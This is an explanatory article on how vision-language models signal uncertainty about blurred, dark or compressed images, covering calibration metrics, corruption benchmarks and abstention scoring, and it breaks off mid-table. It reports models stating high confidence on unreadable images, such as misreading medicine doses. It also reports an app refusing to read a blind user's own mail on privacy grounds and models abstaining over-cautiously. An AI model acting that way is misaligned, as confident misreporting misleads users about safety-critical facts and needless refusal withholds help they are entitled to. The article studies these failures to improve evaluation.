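# How Multimodal Models Report Uncertainty on Degraded Images in Safety-Critical Use

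## What does it mean for a model to report uncertainty about a poor image?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to interpret medical scans, road scenes, factory parts and household product labels, and many of these images are blurred, dark, heavily compressed or affected by glare. A model reports uncertainty when its output gives the user or the surrounding software some reason to think the answer may be wrong.

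Suppose a blind woman photographs a box of tablets in a dim kitchen and asks a phone app what dose they contain. The digits are barely visible in the photograph, but the app replies that each tablet contains 200 mg, when the right figure is 100 mg. This example is invented, but *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports similar errors in real use. In the study, 20 blind and low-vision people used an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for two weeks and submitted 551 diary entries. The app's errors included confusing 100 mg and 200 mg doses of medicine, and it gave confident-sounding answers even when text was unreadable. Participants rated their trust in its information 3.76 out of 5 on average.

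Misreading a digit is an ordinary mistake that people make too. It is dangerous here because a sentence with the wrong digit looks exactly like one with the right digit.

### From photograph to words

A photograph is converted several times before a VLM produces its first word, and most of these conversions can lose detail. The camera's sensor measures the light at each point and stores it as numbers, usually three per pixel, for red, green and blue. The phone then compresses the file. If the picture exceeds a size limit, software shrinks it before passing it to the model.

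According to Anthropic's *Vision*, the documentation for image input to the company's Claude models, Claude processes an image in patches of 28 × 28 pixels, each of which becomes one visual token. (A token is the unit in which a language model takes its input; in text it is a word or a piece of one.) Claude models older than version 4.7 shrink a picture of 3840 × 2160 pixels to 1456 × 819, about a seventh of the original pixels. This reduces a printed digit 40 pixels tall to about 15 pixels, roughly half the height of one patch. Newer Claude models shrink the same picture to 2576 × 1449, which is still under half of the original pixels. Much smaller images can also be reduced. In an example from Anthropic, the older models shrink a scanned A4 page of 1075 × 1520 pixels to 924 × 1307 because it would otherwise need too many tokens. OpenAI uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels, and its GPT-6 Astra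 model accepts up to 2,500 of them at the "high" detail setting, so it shrinks a square image 2,048 pixels wide to 1,600. A developer can instead choose the "original" setting, which leaves most images at full size.

The vision encoder, a neural network, then turns the patches into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent what the patches contain. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL uses a small additional network to compress each 2 × 2 block of these vectors into a single token. *VTCBench* (2025) reports that an image of 896 × 896 pixels becomes 784 tokens, so each token represents a square of 32 × 32 pixels. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how the earlier Qwen2.5-VL then places the vectors in the language model's context, just as it does the vectors for words. Other designs appear among the eleven open models that Vankadaru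 and DuTell compared in *Believing Is Seeing* (2026). Fuyu-8B has no vision encoder, and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision keeps the image vectors out of the text stream and gives the language model a separate connection to them.

From here on, the procedure is the same as for text. The language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one (in the simplest setting, the most likely), adds it to the text and repeats. Nothing in this loop requires the image to contain the answer. Given a black rectangle, the model still computes a full set of probabilities, and some token still has the highest. The model then relies on its language prior, meaning whatever it can guess from the question and from common patterns without using the image. A guess of 200 mg is plausible, for example, because many tablets contain that dose. As Vankadaru and DuTell remark, the answer is fluent either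 way, so the user cannot tell that the model did not use the image.

Degradation is any loss of image quality, and different kinds remove different information. Researchers call it corruption when a program adds it for a test. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, which can close the open side of a 3 so that it could be read as an 8. Noise adds a random amount to each pixel and obscures thin strokes much more than large shapes. JPEG compression works on small blocks and discards the fine variation within them. Anthropic warns that heavy compression can make text hard to read, and that Claude might "hallucinate or make mistakes" on low-quality images. In low light, the sensor captures so little light that the difference between ink and paper approaches the noise level, and the darkest areas round down to zero. Glare pushes pixels to their maximum value, so ink and paper receive the same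 number.

Some image degradation is reversible. Brightening a dim image makes its text readable if the pixel values remain distinct, but nothing can be recovered from a patch of pure black or pure white.

Shrinking an image can cancel out its degradation. Three of the models that Vankadaru and DuTell tested accept only small images of a fixed size, 336 or 224 pixels across. Blur or noise on the full-size picture had almost no effect on these models, because shrinking averaged most of it away. When the researchers applied the same blur and noise after shrinking, the models relied on the image markedly less. A photograph that looks poor to a person may therefore reach a model in much the same state as a good one. Shrinking may also erase the small print in a photograph that looks fine.

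### Doubt about the image and doubt about the model

Suppose that the dark pixels on the tablet box fit "100" and "200" equally well, and that nothing else favours either. Then no reader, human or machine, can be right more than half the time. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty: it lies in the data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of the model's own knowledge, and a better model would have less of it. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, points out that information theory puts a number on the part that lies in the data, through a result called Fano's inequality. Write *Y* for the true answer, *X* for the image, *K* for the number of possible answers and *e* for the error rate of any method of answering. Then

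$$H(Y\mid X)\;\le\; h(e)+e\,\log_2(K-1)$$

where *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, that remains once the image is in hand, and *h*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1−*e*) log₂(1−*e*). Two equally likely doses leave one bit of uncertainty, and the inequality then holds only if *e* is one half. Four equally likely doses leave two bits, and *e* has to be three quarters. A confidence of 0.9 on such an image has no justification, however good the model. Ortiz proposes the word "warrant" for the best accuracy that the evidence can support, and argues that confidence should never exceed it. More training will not raise that limit, though a second photograph with the light on may.

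Uncertainty is also common when the image contains the information but the model fails to extract it. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, assembled 1,859 photographs of household products taken by blind and low-vision people and tested four models on them: Molmo 72B, Llama 3.2 90B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best model was right on 98% of the photographs without quality problems and 75% of those with them. Some of the failures involved products that sighted people could recognise despite blur, rotation or bad framing, but that none of the four models identified fully and accurately.

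Both problems are common in everyday photographs. Davis, Xie and Gurari (2019), in *Challenges for Blind and Vision Impaired Users*, examined 265 pictures of medicine packages that visually impaired people had sent to a question-answering service. Only 46% were legible, and 6% contained complete information. Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020), in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, labelled 39,181 photographs by blind people according to whether each was clear enough for its content to be recognised at all. Such labels are the usual way to distinguish an unreadable image from a weak model, but they are only a rough guide, since software can sometimes recover text from a picture that looks black to a person.

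A model may be uncertain because the image is poor or because the model is bad at reading it, and the remedies differ. The user should take another photograph in the first case, while in the second a pharmacist may be able to read the same one. A single confidence of 0.6 does not distinguish between these cases. A prompt in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) asks for two scores from 0 to 10, one for visual perception and one for reasoning, but a low perception score could still be due to either the lighting or the model.

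### How doubt can reach a user

The most direct way for a model to report uncertainty is with a number. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) prompts small open models to answer and to rate their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. This is stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence. The term also covers hedges such as "probably", "it looks like" and "the label suggests". Hedges suit conversation better than percentages, but they are hard to compare and models use them inconsistently. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) records several replies to a question about one blurry beer can. One describes the blur and then suggests a brand based on the green can and a partial logo. Another names the brand without hedging. A third calls the image "too blurry to accurately determine the specific type of beer". How much doubt a user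 hears would depend on which reply the app happened to show.

That last reply is an abstention, in which the model declines to answer or the system passes the case to a person. Abstention can have causes other than uncertainty, and these are easy to miss. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the app abstained on 59 of 549 answerable questions. It abstained most often when people asked it to read text, mainly because it had classified the content as sensitive. If an app refuses on privacy grounds to read a blind user her own mail, she doesn't learn whether the photograph was legible.

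A request for a better image is more useful than a refusal alone, because it gives the user something to do. Apps such as Seeing AI and Be My AI already guide users in taking photos, but the blind people whom Garg and colleagues surveyed still found it hard to detect and correct quality problems.

Finally, a system can warn the user or decline to give an all-clear. *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026) describes a phone app for handwritten prescriptions in rural Bangladesh. The app does not display "Good to go" if even one line is unreadable, and it asks the user to confirm its less certain guesses. Both safeguards can fail. The app accepted a syrup called Napa as morphine and issued three false interaction warnings, and in another case its own developer confirmed a wrong guess. Asking for confirmation leaves the decision to a user who may be less able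 than the system to judge the answer and who has already seen its guess.

All these forms are visible. There is also a signal that the user never sees unless a developer exposes it: the answer probability, which is the probability that the model itself gave to the words of its answer. Papers often call it internal confidence. Ferdous computes it as a plain average over the *T* tokens of the answer,

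$$c=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

where *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*, *y*₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before it and *x* is the input, image and question together. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes the geometric mean instead, which punishes one doubtful token more. With two tokens at 0.9 and 0.4, the plain average is 0.65 and the geometric mean 0.60. Either way the figure mixes two things, confidence in the answer and confidence in the phrasing. In "each tablet contains 200 mg", most of the tokens are safe whatever the dose, and they pull the average up. Ferdous restricts the average to the answer itself for a related reason: otherwise it would include the digits of the stated confidence, and the two signals would no longer be separate. They can differ a good deal, and Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual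 Weaknesses?*, found that answer probability reflects a model's particular weaknesses far better than stated confidence does.

### Measuring whether the doubt is any use

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and each answer comes with two confidence signals. Signal A is 0.90 for every answer. Signal B is 0.99 for each right answer and 0.60 for each wrong one. Only signal B would help a hospital identify the wrong answers.

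The oldest standard is calibration, the agreement between confidence and how often the answers are right. Answers with a confidence of 0.9 should be right nine times in ten. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

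$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here *M* is the number of bins, *N* the number of answers and *n*ₘ the number of answers in bin *m*. Signal A puts every answer in one bin, with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.90, so its ECE is 0, a perfect score. Signal B puts the 90 right answers in one bin and the ten wrong ones in another. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.01 in the first bin and 0.60 in the second, so its ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.069. Calibration alone is a poor basis for the hospital's choice, because it favors A, which gives no hint as to which ten answers are wrong.

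The Brier score comes closer to common sense. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *c*ᵢ and the outcome *o*ᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-o_i)^2$$

Signal A has a Brier score of 0.090 and signal B has a score of 0.036, where lower is better. The score depends both on how closely a signal matches the average accuracy and on how well it separates correct answers from incorrect ones, so readers cannot tell from a poor score alone which of the two is lacking.

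Error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only the second quality. It is the probability that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. The example has 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, which make 900 pairs. Signal B scores 1 because the correct answer has higher confidence in every pair, while Signal A scores 0.5, the same as random guessing, because every pair is tied. Ferdous recommends AUROC over ECE for VLMs because a nearly constant signal can look well calibrated and still be useless for ranking.

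AUROC has weaknesses of its own. It is undefined when there are no errors, and when 99 of 100 answers are right, it depends entirely on how the one wrong answer ranks against the others. It also ignores the size of the scores. If signal B were 0.12 for every right answer and 0.11 for every wrong one, its AUROC would still be 1, but a person who read those figures on a screen would be badly misled.

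A deployed system usually uses a confidence signal for selective prediction, answering only when the score passes a threshold and abstaining otherwise. Under the rule Ortiz sets out for a system that answers questions about video, the system also abstains if the score is missing, the model chose no answer, or the software cannot parse the reply. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. Plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold rises gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, and a smaller area is better.

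With a threshold of 0.8 on signal B, the system gives the 90 right answers and withholds the ten wrong ones, so coverage is 90% and selective risk is zero. No threshold on signal A separates right answers from wrong ones. At 0.90 or below, the system answers everything and errs 10% of the time; above 0.90 it answers nothing. The risk–coverage curve for A is flat at 10%, and the area under it is 0.10. The curve for B stays at zero until coverage reaches 90%, then rises, and the area under it is about 0.005.

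Ortiz traces the theory of where to set the threshold to work by C. K. Chow in 1970, which made the threshold depend on the harm of abstaining. If a wrong dose is twenty times as bad as a referral to a pharmacist, the app should answer only when its confidence exceeds 0.95, meaning its chance of error is below one in twenty. This calculation treats the confidence as a true probability, so the confidence must be calibrated. A signal with a high AUROC ranks the answers well, and calibration lets someone calculate the threshold from the relative harms instead of finding it by trial on labelled examples.

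Suppose the images become so dark that only 50 of the 100 answers are right. Signal A stays at 0.90. Assume, generously, that signal B is still 0.99 for right answers and 0.60 for wrong ones.

| Signal | Right answers out of 100 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | With a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.5 | answers 100, of which 10 wrong |
| B | 90 | 0.069 | 0.036 | 1 | answers 90, none wrong |
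| A | 50 | 0.400 | 0.410 | 0.5 | answers 100, of which 50 wrong |
| B | 50 | 0.305 | 0.180 | 1 | answers 50, none wrong |

Signal A's output did not change, but it went from perfect calibration to an error of 0.40 because its earlier score had depended on the lighting. A check made only on clear images cannot reveal this problem. Under a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to tune a system and the data it meets in use, every number on the screen can stay the same and become false. Signal B's coverage falls to 50% on dark images, but its answers remain correct. Real signals may not be as reliable, because a threshold tuned on clear images carries no guarantee on dark ones without further conditions.

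Ferdous (2026) reports a result similar to Signal A in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*. In the harshest of three levels of simulated darkness, the small open model Qwen2-VL-2B fell from 99% accuracy to 22% on four-way questions about food photographs, while its average stated confidence was still 0.87. The size of the fall is somewhat uncertain, since Ferdous reports 60% accuracy for the same model and degree of darkness in *Bigger or Cheaper?*.

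These metrics can understate the value of a signal that only falls when the image is poor. Suppose signal C is 0.90 for every answer about a clear image and 0.50 for every answer about a dark one. Within either group it does not separate right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than A's. When the 200 answers are pooled, its AUROC rises to about 0.74. A threshold of 0.8 accepts all the answers about clear images and none about dark ones, which lowers the error rate from 30% across all answers to 10% among those accepted. Such a signal would have been enough in the kitchen. It could come from outside the VLM, through an image-quality gate, a separate check that rejects or flags a poor image before the model answers.

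## How are models tested on degraded images?

To test whether a model's uncertainty rises as images get worse, researchers need degraded images with known answers. Photographs from real users rarely come with both a reliable answer and a clean version for comparison, so most researchers start with clean images that already have questions and answers. They use a program to degrade each image by a set amount, then ask the model the same question about both versions. Because only the image differs, any systematic change in the answers comes from the degradation.

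### ImageNet-C and its scoring

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a method that later tests followed. It tests image classifiers, which only assign a picture to a category. Its test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures: three of noise, four of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness) and four digital effects (changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type has five severity levels, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. The paper discourages training on the same corruptions, because training a network on one kind of blur does not make it robust to another.

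Fog usually hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hardest corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of an old network, AlexNet. For a model *f* and a corruption *c*, with *E* the error rate at severity *s*,

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and the later network ResNet-50 scores 76.7. On clean images, ResNet-50 makes only 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so its lead is much smaller on corrupted images. A second version of the score subtracts each network's clean error first, and by that measure robustness declined slightly from AlexNet to ResNet.

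### What a severity level means

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, applied the same idea to eleven open VLMs from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. They used 49 alterations, 42 of them at three levels. Four of their settings show what the levels amount to:

| Alteration | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (lower is worse) | 80 | 50 | 20 |
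| Gaussian blur, radius in pixels | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Darkening, factor applied to brightness | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The highest level of darkening reduces the pixel value of ink from 40 to 4 and of paper from 200 to 20, so brightening the image can still make the text readable. But two greys at 12 and 14 would both round to 1 and become indistinguishable. The effect of blur also depends on what the question is about. A blur radius of 2.5 pixels can make a digit 15 pixels tall illegible but leave one 150 pixels tall legible.

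Severity levels are not comparable between benchmarks either. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) uses blur radii of 1, 2 and 4 pixels, so its middle level lies between the middle and high levels of Saxena and colleagues. A claim that a model "survives severe blur" means little without the blur radius and image size.

The severity levels also do not predict difficulty well. On MMBench, a set of general questions about pictures, JPEG compression at quality 20 lowered accuracy by an average of 0.3 percentage points for the Qwen3-VL models and 0.6 for the InternVL3.5 models. The mildest level of glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 points across nine models, and its stronger levels did less harm. Saxena and colleagues suspect that models tolerate changes in tone and noise because these leave the layout of each patch intact, while glass blur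 and stretching disturb it. They found that the order of the levels did not match the order of the accuracy drops in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro, a harder set of professional exam questions. These percentages probably overstate the problem, because a difference of a single question, out of 869 in the MMBench sample, was enough to count as a mismatch.

### R-Bench and Bench-C

*R-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets its corruption levels by human perception instead of a parameter. At low strength, people can barely notice the difference. At mid strength, they see it clearly but still understand the image as well as before, and high strength is meant to be bad enough to mislead them. The benchmark defines 33 corruptions across seven steps between scene and model, from the light on the subject through the lens, sensor and file compression to later retouching. It has 1,485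 clean images with questions and a degraded version of each, divided equally among multiple choice, short open answers and captions.

Li and colleagues score a model in two ways. Absolute robustness is its score on the degraded images alone. Relative robustness multiplies the score of its answer on the clean image by the similarity between its clean and degraded answers, so a model scores well only if its clean answer is right and changes little when the image is degraded. They included the clean-image score because earlier work, such as *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (2024), measured only similarity, which would give full marks to a model that repeated the same wrong answer. GPT-4o ranked first of 20 models on both measures, with 0.63 out of 1 for absolute robustness and 0.49 for relative robustness. Stronger degradation also lowers the scores of newer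 small models, at least on some tasks. In *Robust-R1* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 64% at low strength to 57% at high strength on multiple-choice questions, but its score on open questions stayed at 0.49.

In any large benchmark, models give the same answer to many questions however degraded the image is. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, built Bench-C to exclude these questions. They started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions, kept only those on which all three small models used for selection changed their answers as severity rose, and then chose a varied subset of 849. Applying 19 corruptions at five severity levels to each question gives 80,655 degraded cases. The selection makes differences between models easier to see, but Sui and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates no longer represent ordinary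 use.

In tests of 13 open VLMs, degrading the images lowered accuracy by about 7 points on average, because 12% of all answers went from right to wrong and 5% went from wrong to right. Many of the new correct answers were probably accidental, but a benchmark that reports only the net change would count them as robustness.

Sui and colleagues also look at the probability that a model assigns to each option. Let *c* be the probability of the option it chooses and *o* be 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong. The misfit is *g* = |*o* − *c*|. Let *S* be the spread of the probabilities, from 0 when they all fall on one option to 1 when all options are equal. The Robustness Alignment Score compares a degraded image with its clean version:

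$$\mathrm{RAS}=-\Delta g-[\Delta g]_+[-\Delta S]_+-[\Delta S]_+[-\Delta g]_+$$

Here Δ is the change from clean to degraded images, and [*x*]₊ is *x* if positive and 0 otherwise. The first term penalises an increase in misfit. The second adds to the penalty if the model also becomes more decisive, and the third reduces the reward for an improvement that comes with more hesitation.

Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.9 on a clean image, and the degraded version is unreadable. If the model then spreads its probability evenly over four options, its average RAS is −0.275. If it picks one at random and gives it 0.9, the average is −0.60. The score rightly favours the even spread, but still penalises it, although no better response to such an image is possible. On the real data, answers that stayed right lost only about 2 points of probability on average. Sui and colleagues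 call this kind of loss "silent degradation", but it is small compared with the damage from answers that became wrong.

A small drop can also mean that a model scored poorly even on the original images. In *RoboStressBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited pictures of scenes that a robot might face, for example by adding darkness, reflections or clutter, and asked models the same questions before and after. The Qwen3.6 models fell from 64% to 40%, while the InternVL3.5 models went from 10.0% to 9.9%. The InternVL3.5 models look almost perfectly robust because they could hardly do the task even with the unedited pictures.

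### Does programmed damage resemble real damage?

Most benchmarks apply one corruption at a time to a picture taken in good light. *ChEF* (2023) is an early exception, applying sequences of several corruptions at random strengths. A real photo can have several at once. In a dim kitchen, a phone may keep its shutter open longer, which adds motion blur, then amplify a weak signal, which adds noise, and finally compress the result. Wu and colleagues argue that digital noise and blur only partly reflect the conditions in real scenes.

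R-Bench offers some direct evidence because it includes physically produced damage. A robot with a camera took a good photograph of a scene, then another after a change to the lighting, the lens or the camera's steadiness. GPT-4o scored 0.58 on environmental corruptions and 0.57 on camera corruptions, compared with 0.66 on compression. Li and colleagues conclude that models struggle with corruption from real image capture because their training included less of it.

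The human results weaken this conclusion. The five people tested also scored lower on the environment and camera images (0.63 and 0.60) than on compression (0.66), so some of these images or questions were harder. GPT-4o reached 92% and 95% of the human score on the environment and camera images, but only 88% on errors that a program had added to imitate a faulty decoder. The conclusion has stronger support in one group of real faults (strong or weak light, obstacles and camera shake), where GPT-4o reached only 85% of the human score, its widest gap in any group.

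Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*. They added synthetic motion blur to 4,913 sharp photographs that also had versions with real blur. They then compared the sharp, synthetically blurred and really blurred sets using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from each set. A distance of zero would mean identical statistics. The distance to the real blur was 22.9 for the sharp photographs and 15.9 for the synthetically blurred ones. Qiu and colleagues call this a faithful approximation, which is generous because the synthetic blur closed less than a third of the distance. The figures also describe only image statistics and do not measure how often a VLM would err.

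*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025), the largest study of this question, tested models that label every pixel of a street scene rather than VLMs. Their average performance in real bad weather correlated strongly with their average performance on synthetic corruptions. This supports using synthetic tests to choose between VLMs, assuming VLMs behave like the models tested. But a model's error rate on the road may still differ from its error rate on a benchmark, since two sets of scores can correlate perfectly while one is 20 points lower. All these comparisons concern images or task performance, so it remains open whether a model's confidence responds to real darkness as it does to a brightness factor of 0.1.

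### Questions that do not need the picture

A model can answer "What colour is the banana?" with some confidence from a completely black image, and it will usually be right. Such a question cannot test whether a model's uncertainty rises as image quality falls, because the answer is easy to guess without seeing the banana.

Saxena and colleagues estimate the size of this problem by running each benchmark with the images removed. They define visual gain as accuracy on clean images minus accuracy without images. It averages 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-4B answers 31.5% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly with clean images and about 24% with none, though random guessing among the ten options would give 10%. Its average accuracy was slightly higher on the corrupted images than on the clean ones. Because the model was barely using the images, this result doesn't show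 that it is robust to corruption.

The relative corruption error gives a fairer figure by dividing the accuracy drop by the visual gain. At 100%, the corruption has removed all the benefit of having an image. The measure applies to a whole benchmark, so it cannot identify which questions could be answered without the image. Someone has to check each question to find those, as three radiologists did for the medical benchmark in Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), *MedQ-Deg*.

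### When is "I cannot tell" the right answer?

The prompt in VLM-RobustBench instructs the model to reply with only the letter of an option. If the model replied that the picture was too dark, the software would find no matching letter and count an error. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a model scores best if it never abstains. R-Bench also includes open questions, but its scorer compares each reply with the answer for the clean image, so "too blurry" earns little or no credit there either. Developers do not always report results on the open questions. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024), the technical report on InternVL 2.5, gives only the multiple-choice score. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer would reduce the expected score of a blind guess among four options to zero, and a larger deduction would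 make abstaining score better than blind guessing.

Another approach is to let models abstain. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models "unknown" as an answer choice. When random noise made up 75% of the image, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 78%. Molmo-7B chose it 16% of the time, and the other four models at most 3%. When a black mask covered 75% of the image, no model chose it more than 9% of the time.

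The experiment does not show whether the two cautious models were right to abstain so often. Without the option to abstain, most of the models still answered well above chance on heavily degraded images, so the images must have held some usable information. An abstention rate of 81% could be good judgement or excessive caution, and distinguishing the two would require a label for each image stating whether it still supports an answer.

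Benchmark designers disagree on whether the most degraded images should still be answerable. Qiu and colleagues set the top level of their open-ended corruptions, such as noise, at the point where people can still recognise the image. The radiologists who worked with Liu and colleagues discarded images in which the damage had destroyed the features needed for the answer. In both cases every remaining image should be answerable, so a model that abstains is over-cautious. R-Bench's high level is supposed to mislead people, yet the answer for the clean image still counts as correct. If the images really were that bad, lucky guesses would be marked right and honest abstentions wrong. The damage was probably milder than intended, since the human score was 0.67 at all three strengths.

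Neither design can identify a model that abstains at the right moments. For example, a test might contain 100 degraded photographs, of which people can read 80, and offer four answer options for each. Models A and B both answer 76 of the readable ones correctly. On the 20 unreadable ones, A guesses and gets five right, while B declines to answer. A has the higher accuracy, 81% to 76%, although it gave 19 wrong answers and B gave only four. If the designers remove the unreadable photographs, A and B tie at 95%. A test with only unreadable photographs would reveal B's advantage, but a model that refuses everything would also get a perfect score. A useful benchmark therefore needs both kinds of image and should report separately how often the model answers when it should not and how often it declines when it could have answered.

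Labels need to be specific to the question as well as the image. A blurred photograph of a tablet box may be good enough to answer "Is this medicine?" but not "What dose?". Labels like those of Chiu and colleagues, which cover only the image, would not separate these two questions. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) has question-specific labels, but it tests a different problem, in which researchers replace an example's picture, sound or text with unrelated material. Human annotators judged abstention correct in about 98% of cases with all three replaced, but in at most 4% with two replaced, because the one remaining source was usually enough to answer the question.

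Human readers are an imperfect standard. They miss some text that software can recover, and they may "read" text that isn't visible, as when a pharmacist fills in a smudged dose by knowing which doses exist. Readers will also disagree about borderline images. If three out of five read a dose as 200 mg and two read it as 100 mg, a single correct label would overstate how certain the reading is. The best reply to that photograph is a tentative 200 mg with a request for another picture, but a scorer that accepts only an answer or an abstention can't credit it.

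## Do models say they are less sure when the image gets worse?

It depends on how researchers ask. When they ask for a confidence percentage with each answer, most tested models keep giving high numbers as the image gets worse. When they ask in advance how well a model would do on damaged images, most models predict a drop in accuracy, and for blur they usually overestimate it. When the instructions allow a reply such as "unknown", many models use it more as the image gets worse, though often on the wrong questions.

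### A percentage with each answer

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, ran an early test of stated confidence in VLMs. They wrote tricky questions about photographs of Japanese scenes and asked GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision to state a confidence with each answer. Both models were badly overconfident, with most scores between 80% and 100%, even though the photographs had not been degraded.

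In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on 36 easy questions about everyday photographs, 29 hard ones from the Japanese set and 13 counting tasks. They asked each question with the original picture and with versions to which they had added Gaussian noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression at five severity levels. The question sets are small because the researchers checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

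On the easy questions, average confidence was higher than accuracy for every model, corruption and severity level. As severity rose, accuracy slipped while confidence stayed fairly steady, so ECE rose clearly for noise but only very slightly for blur and compression. On the hard questions, ECE rose clearly for all three. In one example, GPT-4V correctly found a tag on a sheep's ear and gave 95% confidence. At the second level of noise, it said there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence. Confidence fell in some cases. As a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto became more blurred, Claude 3 Opus lowered its confidence, but never below 60%, even when it changed its answer to Lake Como in Italy.

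In the counting tasks, the models had to give a range that they were 95% sure contained the right number. Most of the time, fewer than a quarter of the ranges contained it. The models also did badly on the original images, so the task could hardly show an effect of degradation.

Borszukovszki and colleagues also found that refusing more often can improve calibration. GPT-4V had the lowest ECE, and it refused far more often than the other two models on blurred pictures and on the hard questions. Part of this improvement comes from the scoring, which leaves refusals out of both accuracy and confidence. Suppose a model answers 30 questions, states 90% each time and gets 20 right. Its confidence is 23 points too high. If it declines six of the ten questions it would have got wrong, the gap shrinks to 7 points, although it still states 90% for every answer. The user receives fewer wrong answers,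 but the percentage is no better at identifying those that remain. Refusals also don't explain all the differences in calibration, since the three models refused noisy pictures at similar rates and still differed.

These models are old and the samples are small. With 36 questions, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. But larger tests of newer models point in the same direction. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous found that moving from 2 to 7 billion parameters raised the error-detection AUROC of stated confidence only from 0.61 to 0.69. In low light, the AUROC stayed close to chance.

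### A forecast before answering

Kim and Moon instead asked each model to predict how well it would do on a whole class of images. An app could use such a forecast to decide how sharp a photograph must be before trying to read it. They tested 27 open VLMs with 2 to 31 billion parameters and six proprietary ones: three from OpenAI (GPT-5-mini, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra), two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

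Before a model answered any test question, Kim and Moon showed it three example questions with images at one level of degradation and asked what percentage of 100 such questions it would get right. They used three sets of examples and three wordings, and averaged the nine replies. The questions involved reading text, finding small objects in large pictures, recognising attributes such as colour, and reading values from charts. The degradation was much more severe than in most benchmarks. JPEG quality ranged from 20, the harshest setting in the test by Saxena and colleagues, down to 1. Grey rectangles covered between 20% and 95% of the image.

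Kim and Moon scored the predicted fall in accuracy, not the predicted accuracy. If a model forecasts 90% on clean images and 40% on the worst ones, but scores 80% and 50%, it has predicted a fall of 50 points when the real fall was 30. Their baseline was the average fall of the other open models on the same questions. They also varied the number of objects in counting questions, which makes the task harder without damaging the image. The table gives the number of open models in each group.

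| Change to the images | Models analysed | Predicted a fall of at least 10 points | Predicted a larger fall than occurred | Forecast was worse than the other models' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 25 | 24 | 23 | 25 |
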